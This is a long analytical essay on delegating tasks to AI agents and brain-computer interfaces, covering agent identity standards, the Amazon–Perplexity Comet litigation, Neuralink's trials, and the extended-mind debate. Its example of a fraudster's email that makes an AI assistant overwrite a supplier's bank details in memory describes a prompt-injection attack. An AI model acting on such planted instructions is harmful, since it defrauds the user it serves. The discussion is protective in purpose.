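In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, on how organisations that run agents could apply existing identity standards to them. It covers how to identify an agent, limit its access, record on whose behalf it acts and keep logs. The centre proposed a project and invited comments, so the paper imposes no duties. Reusing existing standards takes less work than inventing new ones, but their gaps,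 including the confused deputy problem, remain until somebody fills them.

### A deployed example in scientific computing

Linking identity, approval and logs is much easier inside a single institution. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a website through which scientists use AI agents to build and run large computations on shared machines. A scientist signs in with her university account. At the start of each session, the platform creates a new token in her name for the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to computers. Everything in her workspace runs under her identity, including the agent, which has no account of its own and no privileges that she lacks.

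By default, the agent may edit files in the user's project without asking. It needs her consent to write elsewhere in her home directory, because a change there could loosen the agent's own restrictions. It must also ask before it submits a computation, even if she has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

One user ran a reconstruction of the Event Horizon Telescope's images of the black hole M87. The first two attempts failed because three of the four software packages the reconstruction needed were missing. An agent found the cause in the error records, then rebuilt the packages with the user's approval and resubmitted the work. The third attempt completed all 55 jobs less than an hour after the first failure. The scheduler received every job under the user's identity.

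This arrangement makes it clear whose computing allowance the agent has used. But the scheduler's log does not distinguish between person and agent, because Thareja and colleagues deliberately record a job submitted by an agent as a job submitted by its user. Other records partly make up for this. The platform always keeps figures on each user's sessions and on how long the agent's tools ran, but it stores the text of conversations and the agent's exact commands only if the user opts in. A scientist who declines has more privacy, but she also has less evidence if she later has to show that the agent, not she, made a mistake.

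The evidence comes from case studies and deployment tests in which the identity and approval mechanisms worked, but these don't measure whether users would reject a harmful request. Approval fatigue could weaken the approval mechanisms, as it does with coding agents.

Thareja and colleagues expect the same pattern to suit other settings where someone else owns the resources an agent uses. The invoice is a harder case, because no single organisation signs the clerk in to the mail service, the payment firm and the bank. Studio partly solves this problem for computing. A scientist who wants to use another institution's machines must already have an allocation there, so the institution has agreed to her use of them. She also submits the job that connects them herself, rather than leaving that step to the agent.

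### Amazon against Perplexity

A company may object when a customer lets an AI agent use her account on its service. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court over this since November 2025. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders for her. Amazon accused Perplexity of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a customer, and of refusing to stop when asked.

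Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and restrict them to the public parts of its website, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026). Amazon alleged that Comet neither identified itself nor stayed within those public parts, and that Amazon could not distinguish Comet's activity from a person's. The terms would have barred Comet from customers' accounts even if it had identified itself.

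In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet from Amazon customers' accounts. She found that Amazon would probably win its claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law from 1986. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On that view, a customer can't grant an outside company access that the platform has refused.

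The appeal depended on who was accessing Amazon. Comet runs on the user's computer. Its assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions about where to go next, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*. The browser communicates with Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact it directly. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser's autofill, which enters a user's address. Amazon replied that the assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers were directing it, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*.

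Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, so the judges looked for an analogy. According to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the hearing that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in. A second judge asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the ban. It held that the user is the one accessing Amazon and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. The ruling was the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on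 Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place.

The ruling does not give customers a right to use any agent they like on a platform. The court limited it to the meaning of "access" in the anti-hacking laws and to the facts before it, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. It also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, commenting beneath McCarthy's post on the case, thinks the reasoning gives courts reason to examine how much an agent's provider does. A provider that does enough could legally count as the one acting, but nobody yet knows how much is enough.

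Amazon then relied more on contracts and technical barriers. On 20 September, it began blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and seemed to store customers' login details. When it launched Muse, Meta had said the agent could use passwords without seeing them. That reduces the risk of a leaked password, but the agent can still misuse the customer's account once it has logged in.

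Amazon compares shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity says people should be free to choose their own AI, and that Amazon wants to keep its Comet browser out because agents don't look at advertisements. Amazon has a stronger case for requiring agents to identify themselves than for excluding every agent that does. Identification would help Amazon investigate disputed orders, while a blanket exclusion also protects its advertising and prevents customers from using agents that would help them.

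On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, the judge dismissed parts of the complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The judge decided only that these claims could succeed if Amazon's allegations are true, which Amazon still has to prove.

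## Implants and other hardware, compared with software

When someone gives instructions through a brain implant, a program has to infer the request from electrical activity before any agent or website receives it, so it can be uncertain whether the person made that request. In the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, by contrast, nobody doubted that the customer had asked for the purchase.

### From brain activity to a command

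A brain-computer interface (BCI), which some researchers call a brain-machine interface, records neural activity and turns it into commands. Suppose the accounts clerk is paralysed and uses a BCI to choose between a "hold" button on the left of her screen and a "pay" button on the right. She tries to move her hand left. Electrodes in her motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, pick up the activity of nearby cells. The device reduces the recording to *features*, such as how many times each cell fired in the last fiftieth of a second. The decoder uses these features to estimate the movement she intended. A cursor controller then moves the pointer, smooths out jitter and determines whether a pause counts as a click. The clerk watches the pointer and adjusts her effort.

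Attempted movements can also stand for letters. Smithsonian Magazine's *An experimental brain implant allows people with paralysis to type their thoughts* describes two people who typed by attempting 30 different finger movements, each selecting a key. One of them reached 47 characters a minute with 81 per cent accuracy.

A speech brain-computer interface estimates the sounds a person is trying to say, and a language model assembles them into likely words. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, has tested one with a man who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually destroys muscle control. According to Particle.news' *Neuralink Shows Brain Implant Turning Thought Into Spoken Words for ALS Patient*, engineers trained the decoder by having him say sentences aloud, then mouth them, then only imagine saying them.

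Each stage can add an error of its own.

| Stage | Error it can add | Can the user see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | They shift or fail, so the recording misses cells | Not directly, though control gets worse |
| Signal features | Electrical noise passes for brain activity | No |
| Decoder | "Left" comes out as "right", or one speech sound as another | Only through its effect on the screen |
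| Cursor controller or language model | A pause becomes a click, or a garbled word becomes a plausible wrong one | A wrong click, usually; a plausible word, only if she rereads |
| Action | The computer carries out a command she did not mean, or one she gave on false information | If the screen shows the result |
| Feedback | A delay leads her to correct a movement that was already right | Often not, since the screen is what she would check |
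| Recalibration | The program learns from examples in which she was not doing what it assumed | Not at the time |

Language models probably make speech brain-computer interfaces more accurate overall, but the remaining errors can be harder to spot. If the decoder can't distinguish "fifteen thousand" from "fifty thousand", the language model will choose whichever fits the sentence better. Someone reading the output would notice a nonsense word at once but might miss a plausible wrong number.

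Electrodes failed in Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, when some of the threads carrying them pulled back from his brain. The company changed its software to get more out of the remaining signals. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a digest of the company's publications, reports that the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants after Neuralink made corrections.

Recorded signals also drift even when nothing has failed, so a decoder that works on Monday may do worse on Friday. To recalibrate it, the user typically follows prompts such as "move left" while the program pairs her brain activity with each prompt. If her attention wanders, the program learns the wrong pairing. Łysoń (2026) writes in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* that the more interesting test of a BCI is now whether it can work every day without the user constantly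 having to show what she means. Neuralink says it used more than 50,000 hours of participants' recordings to train more stable decoders, and that some users now calibrate for ten minutes a week instead of ten minutes a day.

Implant software trained on one person can also be adapted for another. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that Neuralink transferred a model from one participant to another and kept 99 per cent of its internal settings fixed. The company says the model outperformed the second participant's existing decoder. Reusing models this way could spare new users a lot of training, but a flaw in the shared settings could affect all of them.

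### Devices that also stimulate

The BCIs described so far read from the brain. Other devices send signals into the nervous system, and some do both. Neuralink's active trials concern speech and control of devices, but its *Clinical Trials* page lists an upcoming trial for people with severe vision impairment. An implant can restore visual perception only by stimulating the nervous system.

Deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, sends electrical pulses through electrodes deep in the brain. Conventional devices deliver the pulses at a constant setting. Adaptive devices also record brain activity, usually tracking a rhythm of about 13 to 30 cycles a second that tends to strengthen when movement becomes slow and stiff. The device increases stimulation when the rhythm strengthens and reduces it when the rhythm weakens, within limits that a clinician has set. The US Food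 and Drug Administration approved an adaptive system for Parkinson's disease in 2025.

This is close to the loop that Clynes and Kline proposed for their drug capsule. The patient does not approve each adjustment, so she is on the loop at most, and the clinician exercises much of the control by setting limits in advance.

When a device only reads, its errors appear on a screen or in the movement of a robotic arm, where the user may see them. Errors in stimulation affect the user's body or perceptions directly. A patient who receives too much stimulation may notice involuntary movements or slurred speech, but she can't tell from them whether the device misread the rhythm or the clinician set the limits too high. Deep brain stimulation can sometimes alter patients' mood or make them more impulsive, and they may then be less able to judge that something is wrong.

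### Sharing control with the system

Brain signals are noisy, so some BCIs combine them with information from other sources, an approach known as *shared control*. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* found that 18 of the papers it covered, or 27 per cent, discussed shared control explicitly. The levels of shared control range from sensors that only give the user information, for instance about an obstacle in front of a wheelchair, to devices that do part of the driving.

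One simple way to share control is to take a weighted average:

command = *a* × decoded user signal + (1 − *a*) × system's estimate of the goal

The system turns its estimate into a movement towards the goal with the highest estimated probability. The weight *a* ranges from 0, where the user has no influence, to 1, where only her decoded signal is used.

Suppose *a* is 0.4 and the clerk has noticed the new bank details. She tries to move the cursor left to "hold", and the decoder correctly produces −10 millimetres per second, where the minus sign means left. She has paid this supplier every month for years, so the system estimates that she wants "pay" and contributes +10. The result is

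command = 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (+10) = −4 + 6 = +2.

The cursor moves slowly towards "pay", although the decoder has read her perfectly. She would need a decoded signal of −15 just to stop it. If the decoder never produces more than 10 in either direction, she can't reach "hold" unless the system changes its estimate. With *a* at 0.5, her signal and the system's would cancel out, and with *a* above that, the cursor would move towards "hold".

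The same weighting helps the clerk when she wants to pay a genuine invoice. If noise turns her signal into −2, the command is −0.8 + 6 = +5.2, and the cursor still moves in the right direction. At any one moment, the system can't distinguish a noisy wish to pay from a real wish to hold. A designer could let *a* rise when the user's signal keeps pointing the same way, because noise, unlike a change of mind, tends to average out over time. The cursor would then follow the clerk's real wish after a short delay.

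Other systems detect a particular mental state and then start a complete automatic action, such as reaching for a cup, instead of blending the signals. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that this can outperform direct control by the user, but that users preferred to have more control. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, an editorial, describes work by Douglas and colleagues in which giving the system more autonomy reduced users' workload without making them less accurate. Someone who tires after an hour of steering may reasonably give up some control to keep using the device all day.

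In a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Lee and colleagues tested an "AI copilot" for a brain-computer interface (BCI). Their BCI needs no surgery because it reads electrical activity through the scalp, using electroencephalography (EEG). According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Brain-AI System Translates Thoughts Into Movement*, the decoder combined a neural network with a Kalman filter, which updates a running estimate as each noisy measurement arrives. Three healthy people and one man with a spinal cord injury used the BCI to move a cursor to targets, with and without a copilot that inferred where they wanted to go.

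With the AI copilot, the paralysed participant hit targets at 3.9 times his unaided rate. This Life Mag's *An AI Copilot Quadrupled the Performance of This Wearable Brain-Reading Device* (2025) reports that the healthy participants' success rate doubled. In a second task, participants used a robotic arm to move four coloured blocks to randomly placed markers, while a camera showed the copilot where the blocks and markers were. The paralysed participant could not complete this task alone, but with the copilot he succeeded 93 per cent of the time. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* reports that he took about six and a half minutes.

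In a reaction published by Science Media Centre España, an expert calls the study a preliminary proof of concept and says the copilot helps without taking control away from the user. The second claim is harder to establish from these results. The researchers assigned the goals, so the participants, unlike the clerk with the altered invoice, had no reason to want something the copilot would not expect. A copilot that can see four blocks and their markers also has few plausible goals to choose from. Running it on scrambled brain signals is one way to find out how much it achieves by guessing.

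Even so, the paralysed man moved blocks that he could not move when he controlled the arm alone. Being able to do this mattered more to him than keeping sole control.

### The feeling of being in control

Users can't see the value of *a*, so they have to judge from experience whether an action was theirs. Psychologists call the feeling of causing one's own actions the *sense of agency*.

Serino and colleagues (2022) studied the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action, in a man with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) who had 96 electrodes in his motor cortex. A computer decoded the hand movement he was attempting and electrically stimulated his forearm muscles to move his hand. In each trial, he attempted a movement on cue, then rated how far he felt he had caused the movement. The researchers separately controlled whether what he saw and how the stimulation moved his hand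 matched or contradicted the decoded command, which gave four combinations.

His sense of agency was stronger when the feedback matched the command. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, a later analysis that includes data from this experiment, reports that activity in his motor cortex reflected whether the feedback matched and varied with his ratings. It also links brain rhythms before the movement to agency, so the feeling does not depend only on what happens afterwards. The implant data come from one man, although the researchers also ran a version of the experiment with healthy volunteers and scalp electrodes.

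People can still feel in control when what they see does not match what they did. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) altered what participants saw while they controlled a device with their brain activity. When the alteration corrected an action participants were controlling badly, their sense of agency could remain high and even increase.

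In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (Caspar, De Beir and colleagues, 2021), people learned to control a robotic hand by imagining movements, and felt less agency when they had less control over it. The feeling of agency is therefore some evidence of actual control. But the result from Evans and colleagues suggests that a copilot could steer a poor movement to the right target and leave the user convinced that she did it herself. If she relies on that feeling to decide when to intervene, she may trust the system most when it controls most of the movement.

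One Neuralink participant said of a new decoder that the cursor "just glided where I wanted it to go". A user might say this because the decoder read their intentions well or because the system guessed the targets correctly.

### Neuralink's trials

Neuralink first implanted its device in a person in January 2024. It had 21 participants by late January 2026 and reported more than 30 that November. On 25 November it announced that the FDA had allowed it to start LINK, which it calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. A pivotal trial provides the main evidence a regulator uses to decide whether a device can be sold.

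Silverman points out in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink has permission to run a human trial of its implant, which remains experimental and has not been approved. The company did not say how many people would take part or how long the trial would last.

Some Neuralink participants typed up to 40 words a minute by associating ten letters with ten imagined fingers, according to company figures reported by Tesla Mag. In October 2026, Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second for controlling a cursor and put the average for an able-bodied person using a mouse at 8 to 10.

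A common version of this measure multiplies net correct selections per second (correct minus wrong) by log₂(N − 1), where N is the number of targets. On a grid of 1,025 squares, each net correct selection is worth log₂(1,024) = 10 bits, so 11.32 bits per second would mean slightly more than one net correct selection a second. This measures how fast someone can select a target that a program has picked out. It is a good test of the decoder, but an implant that selects targets faster than a mouse would not help a clerk read an invoice any faster.

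Neuralink reports speech at 75 words a minute, with 5.8 per cent of words wrong, from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. These figures come from one participant's first week of use. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) notes that Neuralink has not published a peer-reviewed paper on the result or said what kind of task the participant was doing. Neuralink plans to recruit about six people for the trial, called VOICE, whose main outcome is safety.

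A rate of 75 words a minute is about half the speed of ordinary English conversation, which runs at roughly 150, but it could still transform the life of someone who can't speak. The error rate matters more when the words are instructions. If errors were independent, a ten-word instruction at 94.2% word accuracy would come through intact with probability 0.942¹⁰ ≈ 0.55. Many errors would be harmless, such as "a" for "the", but in "pay fifteen thousand to the supplier's old account", several words have to be right.

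### An implant that instructs an agent

In late October 2026, Neuralink showed a prototype that connects an implant to an AI agent. Its engineers spent 72 hours building and testing new functions with a VOICE participant who has ALS. With one of these functions, when he imagined saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, Grok, an AI system from another of Musk's companies, would carry out the task on his computer. 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026) describes the demonstration, in which Grok took over the screen and opened YouTube.

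Another function connected the implant to his iPhone so that a synthetic voice could speak his words over the phone, and he used it to call his wife.

CHIP Polska's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) stresses that these are prototypes that one person has tried. The demonstration shows that the connection is possible, but Neuralink has not published detailed data on how accurately the system recognises commands or how reliably it works with Grok.

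The prototype does help separate the implant's effect on control from the agent's. The clerk could use either a keyboard or an implant, and with either one she could operate the accounting program herself or tell an agent to pay this month's invoices, which makes four possible arrangements.

If she operates the program herself, she opens each invoice, moves to each field and presses each button. 凤凰网 estimates that a task can take dozens or even more than a hundred such steps with a thought-controlled cursor, and the user has to watch throughout. This is slow, but she can notice something and stop at any step. If she instructs an agent, she gives it one sentence and it chooses the steps. She loses those chances to stop whether she typed the sentence or imagined saying it. Either way, the agent may follow her instruction faithfully and still pay the fraudulent invoice, and its permissions and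 approval gates determine whether she has a chance to stop it.

An implant makes a difference when a paralysed user instructs an agent and when she tries to stop it, because the decoder can misread either command. A clerk at a keyboard might stop the agent by pressing a key or closing the laptop, but the implant user may have to send "stop" through the same decoder that misread her instruction. If the signal has drifted, both commands may fail for the same reason. A carer in the room or a switch that responds to a small remaining movement would give her a separate way to stop the agent.

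Until the October session, the participant had a similar switch, a physical button he pressed to start and finish decoding. The new prototype detects from brain activity when he is trying to speak. This is valuable for people with ALS, who may eventually be unable to press a button, but the button also ensured that nothing he imagined saying reached the computer unless he had deliberately switched the decoder on. The automatic version can start when he doesn't mean to speak or fail to start when he does, and Neuralink has not reported how often either happens.

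In the prototype, the agent mostly determines what the user can influence, and the implant mostly determines how reliably he can do so. If the agent asked him before every purchase, he would have more decisions to make, but he would need a decoder accurate enough to convey his answers. Improving the decoder alone would not give him more decisions.

Musk predicts that within a few years the output of Neuralink's device will far exceed the fastest human speech or typing, according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026). An AI agent can already carry out many actions from one short sentence, so if the goal is more actions per minute, anyone with a keyboard can get most of the gain without an implant.

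### Software and hardware compared

| | Software coupling | Hardware augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Ordinary typing, clicking or speech | As fast as a mouse in company tests; about half the speed of conversation for speech |
| Ease of withdrawal | Close the program and revoke its permissions | Switching off may be quick, but removing an implant takes surgery |
| Remote updates | Can change what the program does | Can also change how a device reads or stimulates the user |
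| Logs | Commands, and sometimes who or what issued them | To explain a command, also the recorded signals, the decoder's output and any assistance |
| If the maker stops support | The user loses the service and may find another | The device stays in the body and may be impossible to repair |
| Chance to reconsider | While typing, and before pressing Enter | While the cursor moves or before the decoded words take effect, if the design allows it |

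Switching off a device can be harder than it appears in the table. A person who speaks through an implant can't speak once she turns it off, and a Parkinson's patient's severe symptoms may return when stimulation ends. Both can withdraw, but doing so can harm them in a way that closing a program doesn't harm the clerk.

Software updates can help people who already have an implant, as they helped Arbaugh when his threads moved. However, a user learns to produce the signals that her decoder responds to, and an update may suddenly make that skill less useful. UCSF Health's *How a Paralyzed Man Moved a Robotic Arm Using a Brain-Computer Interface* describes a decoder that adjusts to changes in the brain as the user learns. When the user and the decoder are both adapting, she may find it difficult to tell whether she or the program caused a mistake.

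An ordinary computer log would record only that someone pressed "pay". In the example of shared control, that entry would make the clerk look responsible for a movement she was resisting. An investigator could clear her only if the device had stored the decoded −10, the system's +10 and the weight of 0.4. Those three numbers take up very little space. The raw neural recording could also show whether the decoder had misread her, but it contains far more private information.

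Patients can lose the use of an implant when its maker withdraws, as some people with retinal implants from the American company Second Sight did. The company's Argus II restored limited vision by sending images from a camera on a pair of glasses to electrodes on the retina. More than 350 people received Second Sight's implants. The company stopped making them in 2019 and nearly went out of business in 2020. In 2022, Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that patients had been left with unsupported technology. When a part failed, some permanently lost their artificial vision while the electrodes remained in their eyes.

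Someone whose electrodes only work with one company's equipment can't switch to a competitor if that company fails, whereas a business that loses its invoice software usually can, with a few weeks of disruption. Spare parts, published technical specifications and money set aside for future care could all reduce the risk to the implant user, but they have to be in place before the company fails.

Implants do not necessarily give people less time to reconsider. When a cursor moves across the screen, the clerk can see where it is heading and pull it back before it reaches "pay". Neuralink has also demonstrated a "teleporting" cursor that jumps directly to the target the decoder infers. This saves time, but she can no longer correct the cursor on its way. Designers could give her time to correct it by having the cursor highlight its target and wait before clicking.

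With speech, the system could display the decoded sentence and ask the user to confirm it. Suppose the decoder gets the one crucial word in an instruction wrong 5.8 per cent of the time. The user notices 90 per cent of these errors and answers "no", but the decoder misreads 2 per cent of those answers as "yes". About 7 in 1,000 instructions would then go ahead with the wrong word, compared with 58 in 1,000 without confirmation (0.058 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.007).

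## Where the person ends and the system begins

Most people would say that a decoder misread a clerk if it turned her "hold" into "pay", but that she made a mistake if her own memory failed and she paid the wrong supplier. These judgments depend on a line between a person and her equipment, and philosophers have disagreed for almost thirty years about where to draw it.

### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that part of a person's mind can lie outside her body. Clark believed this more strongly than Chalmers did.

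Clark and Chalmers begin with the video game Tetris, in which a player has to judge whether a falling shape fits a gap. Rotating the shape in her head takes about a second, while rotating it on the screen takes about three-tenths of a second, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button just to see whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. If the implant's work is part of her thinking, they see no good reason to exclude the button's, since both do the same job. The general rule, which philosophers call the *parity principle*, is that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does work that people would readily call thinking had it happened inside the head.

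Clark and Chalmers's best-known example concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the information was in his notebook.

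Four features make the case convincing. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant, he can easily retrieve its information, and he accepts that information automatically. He also consciously accepted it in the past, which is why it is there. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this past acceptance is necessary, because people may acquire beliefs subliminally or through memory tampering.

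That doubt matters to anyone who stores facts in a program. Suppose the clerk keeps suppliers' bank details in an AI assistant's memory and always uses what it gives her. A fraudster sends an email that causes the assistant to replace one supplier's account number with the fraudster's. The clerk has never seen the new number. If constancy, access and automatic endorsement are enough for belief, she now believes it is the supplier's. If she must also have endorsed the entry in the past, she doesn't believe it, and the entry is just a false record. Clark and Chalmers ask the same question about a notebook that someone has tampered with, and leave it open.

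### Using a tool and having a larger mind

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa mock the idea that a tool can become part of a mind by imagining a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because a mathematician is using it. They argue that one thing can interact constantly with another without being part of it. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract, for example, are not part of the muscle. Likewise, Otto's notebook might be only a tool, however often he uses it. Adams and Aizawa use the term *coupling-constitution fallacy* for the mistake of inferring that one thing is part of another because the two interact.

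Adams and Aizawa think that a process must involve *non-derived content* to be cognitive. A white flag means surrender because people agreed that it should, and the ink in Otto's notebook gets its meaning from the conventions of English, but nobody agreed that a certain pattern of brain activity should mean "tree". They also argue that brains process information by different principles from consumer electronics. Part of their evidence was that such devices couldn't process language or recognise faces in varied conditions. Phones now do both, so that evidence no longer supports the claim, though the principles may still differ.

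Clark answered Adams and Aizawa in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, and *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (Piredda, 2017) also defends the extended mind. One reply is that the argument never rested on interaction alone. For Clark and Chalmers, the notebook counts because its contents guide Otto's actions in the way that beliefs guide other people's. A pencil can also be part of something that thinks without thinking itself, since a single neuron doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 either. This answers the charge of fallacy but doesn't explain what makes a process cognitive, and Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no well-established theory of that.

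Neither side thinks being inside the skull settles whether something is part of the mind. Adams and Aizawa hold that cognition happens only in the brain, but as a matter of fact, not by definition. A chip in the brain would have to pass the same tests as anything else, and it would fail if its signals had only the meanings engineers assigned to them.

### Degrees of integration

Instead of asking whether a thing is part of the mind, Heersmink (2014), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, asks how closely a person and a thing work together. He proposes eight dimensions, all matters of degree:

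- *Information flow*: whether information goes one way, goes out and comes back, or passes back and forth so that each step depends on the last.
- *Reliability*: whether the person can get at the information when she needs it.
- *Durability*: how long and how regularly she uses the thing.
- *Trust*: whether she takes its information to be true.
- *Procedural transparency*: how little attention she needs in order to use it.
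- *Informational transparency*: how easily she understands what it presents.
- *Individualization*: how far she has adapted it to herself.
- *Transformation*: how far using it has changed her brain, her skills or the thing itself.

A road sign scores low on several of these dimensions, and a draft that a writer has worked on for months scores high on most. Heersmink refuses to rank them, so his scheme can't settle which of two systems with different profiles is closer to the person. It does show that a system can be close in some respects and remote in others. A decoder trained on one woman's signals is highly individual, and after months of practice she may use it without thinking, yet she can't read anything it computes.

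Heersmink also explains that people trust their own notes partly because they assume nobody else has changed them, and that a network weakens this trust because it lets others make changes. He describes an Australian advertisement in which a parent shops from a list on a smartphone while a child at home adds things to it.

### Four systems and four conditions

Clark and Chalmers wrote their conditions for stored beliefs, and some couplings fit them much better than others.

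| System | Constant use | Easy access | Automatic endorsement | Past endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant with memory | If she habitually asks it before acting | Yes, while the service is running | Plausible for facts she gave it; riskier for new answers | Yes for facts she gave it; no for its inferences about her |
| Agent under her login | It may work when she isn't thinking about the task | She can read its logs, with effort | Common, if she approves without reading | Yes for her instructions; no for its individual choices |
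| BCI decoder | Yes, for every command | Yes, until the signals drift | It may act before she can endorse anything | She supplied training examples but never saw what it learned |
| Adaptive brain stimulator | It runs without her consulting it | She has nothing to look up | She has nothing to endorse | She agreed to the treatment, not to each adjustment |

The assistant comes closest to Otto's notebook. In an interview quoted by Stephen Downes, Clark expects people to get used to extending their minds with personalised AI. But Otto's notebook only gives back what he wrote, while an assistant also composes text that nobody has endorsed. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a separate concept, related to both intention and extension, for drawing and writing with generative AI. Access to an assistant is also less secure than access to a notebook. New Scientist reports that Clark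 is concerned that people who rely on generative AI and other online services are vulnerable if those services become unavailable.

An agent that pays invoices under the clerk's login fits less well. Its payments carry her name, but that shows only whose credentials it used. A file of her standing instructions might count as an extension of her intentions, but the choice to pay one particular account at two in the morning was never in her head or in anything she had consulted. Clark wrote that the organism remains the core of extended thinking and "currently the most active element". *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes this view and challenges it, partly with the idea that people can extend a machine's cognition. An agent that works all night and needs the clerk only for a password looks more like that case than like Otto's.

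The decoder lies between an intention and an act, so it resembles the nerves that run to a muscle. If it were part of the clerk's mind, its misreading "hold" as "pay" would suggest that she had partly meant to pay. It seems more accurate to say that she meant to hold and the decoder failed, as when a hand slips. Her feeling of control can't show which account is right, because people can feel that they caused a movement even when a system has corrected it.

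*Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) discusses a woman whose depression had not responded to several treatments. Her implant detected brain activity linked to her symptoms and stimulated her brain when that activity reached a threshold. Some philosophers use a stricter test than parity, which requires continuous influence in both directions. The implant plausibly passes this test, although it stores no facts for her to believe. Tesink and colleagues do not argue that minds extend into devices, but they conclude that if minds do, the implant could in time become one of the things that physically produce her mental states.

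Both implants therefore meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions less well than a paper notebook does, and whether the stimulator counts as part of the person depends on the test. *When technology becomes part of you*, by Velasco, Motoki and colleagues, distinguishes two modes of integration that also don't depend on whether the technology is inside the skull. In *fusion*, technology works as an extension of the body, as an advanced prosthetic does. In *symbiosis*, the person and the system share control, as with both AI copilots and brain stimulators that adjust themselves.

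### Trusting a system and overseeing it

In a later version of the endorsement condition, which Adams and Aizawa quote, Clark wrote that the information "should not usually be subject to critical scrutiny", but human oversight requires that scrutiny. The system fails Clark's condition and remains a tool if the clerk doubts every answer. Once she stops doubting it, it is a better candidate for being part of her mind, but she is also less likely to catch its errors.

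The word "usually" allows exceptions. People trust their memories by default but still go back to check that they locked the door. The clerk could accept an assistant's reminders about delivery dates without question but check every new account number. Heersmink distinguishes trust that a person assumes from trust she reaches by evaluating the information. A good record over many checks would justify the second kind.

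But she can't use the system to check itself, just as Otto can't find an error in his notebook by rereading it. As she moves more of her knowledge into one system, she has fewer independent sources to check it against. A company that wants her to oversee the system has to keep some of those sources, even if only a paper contract with the supplier's telephone number.

### The proposal to treat AI as part of the self

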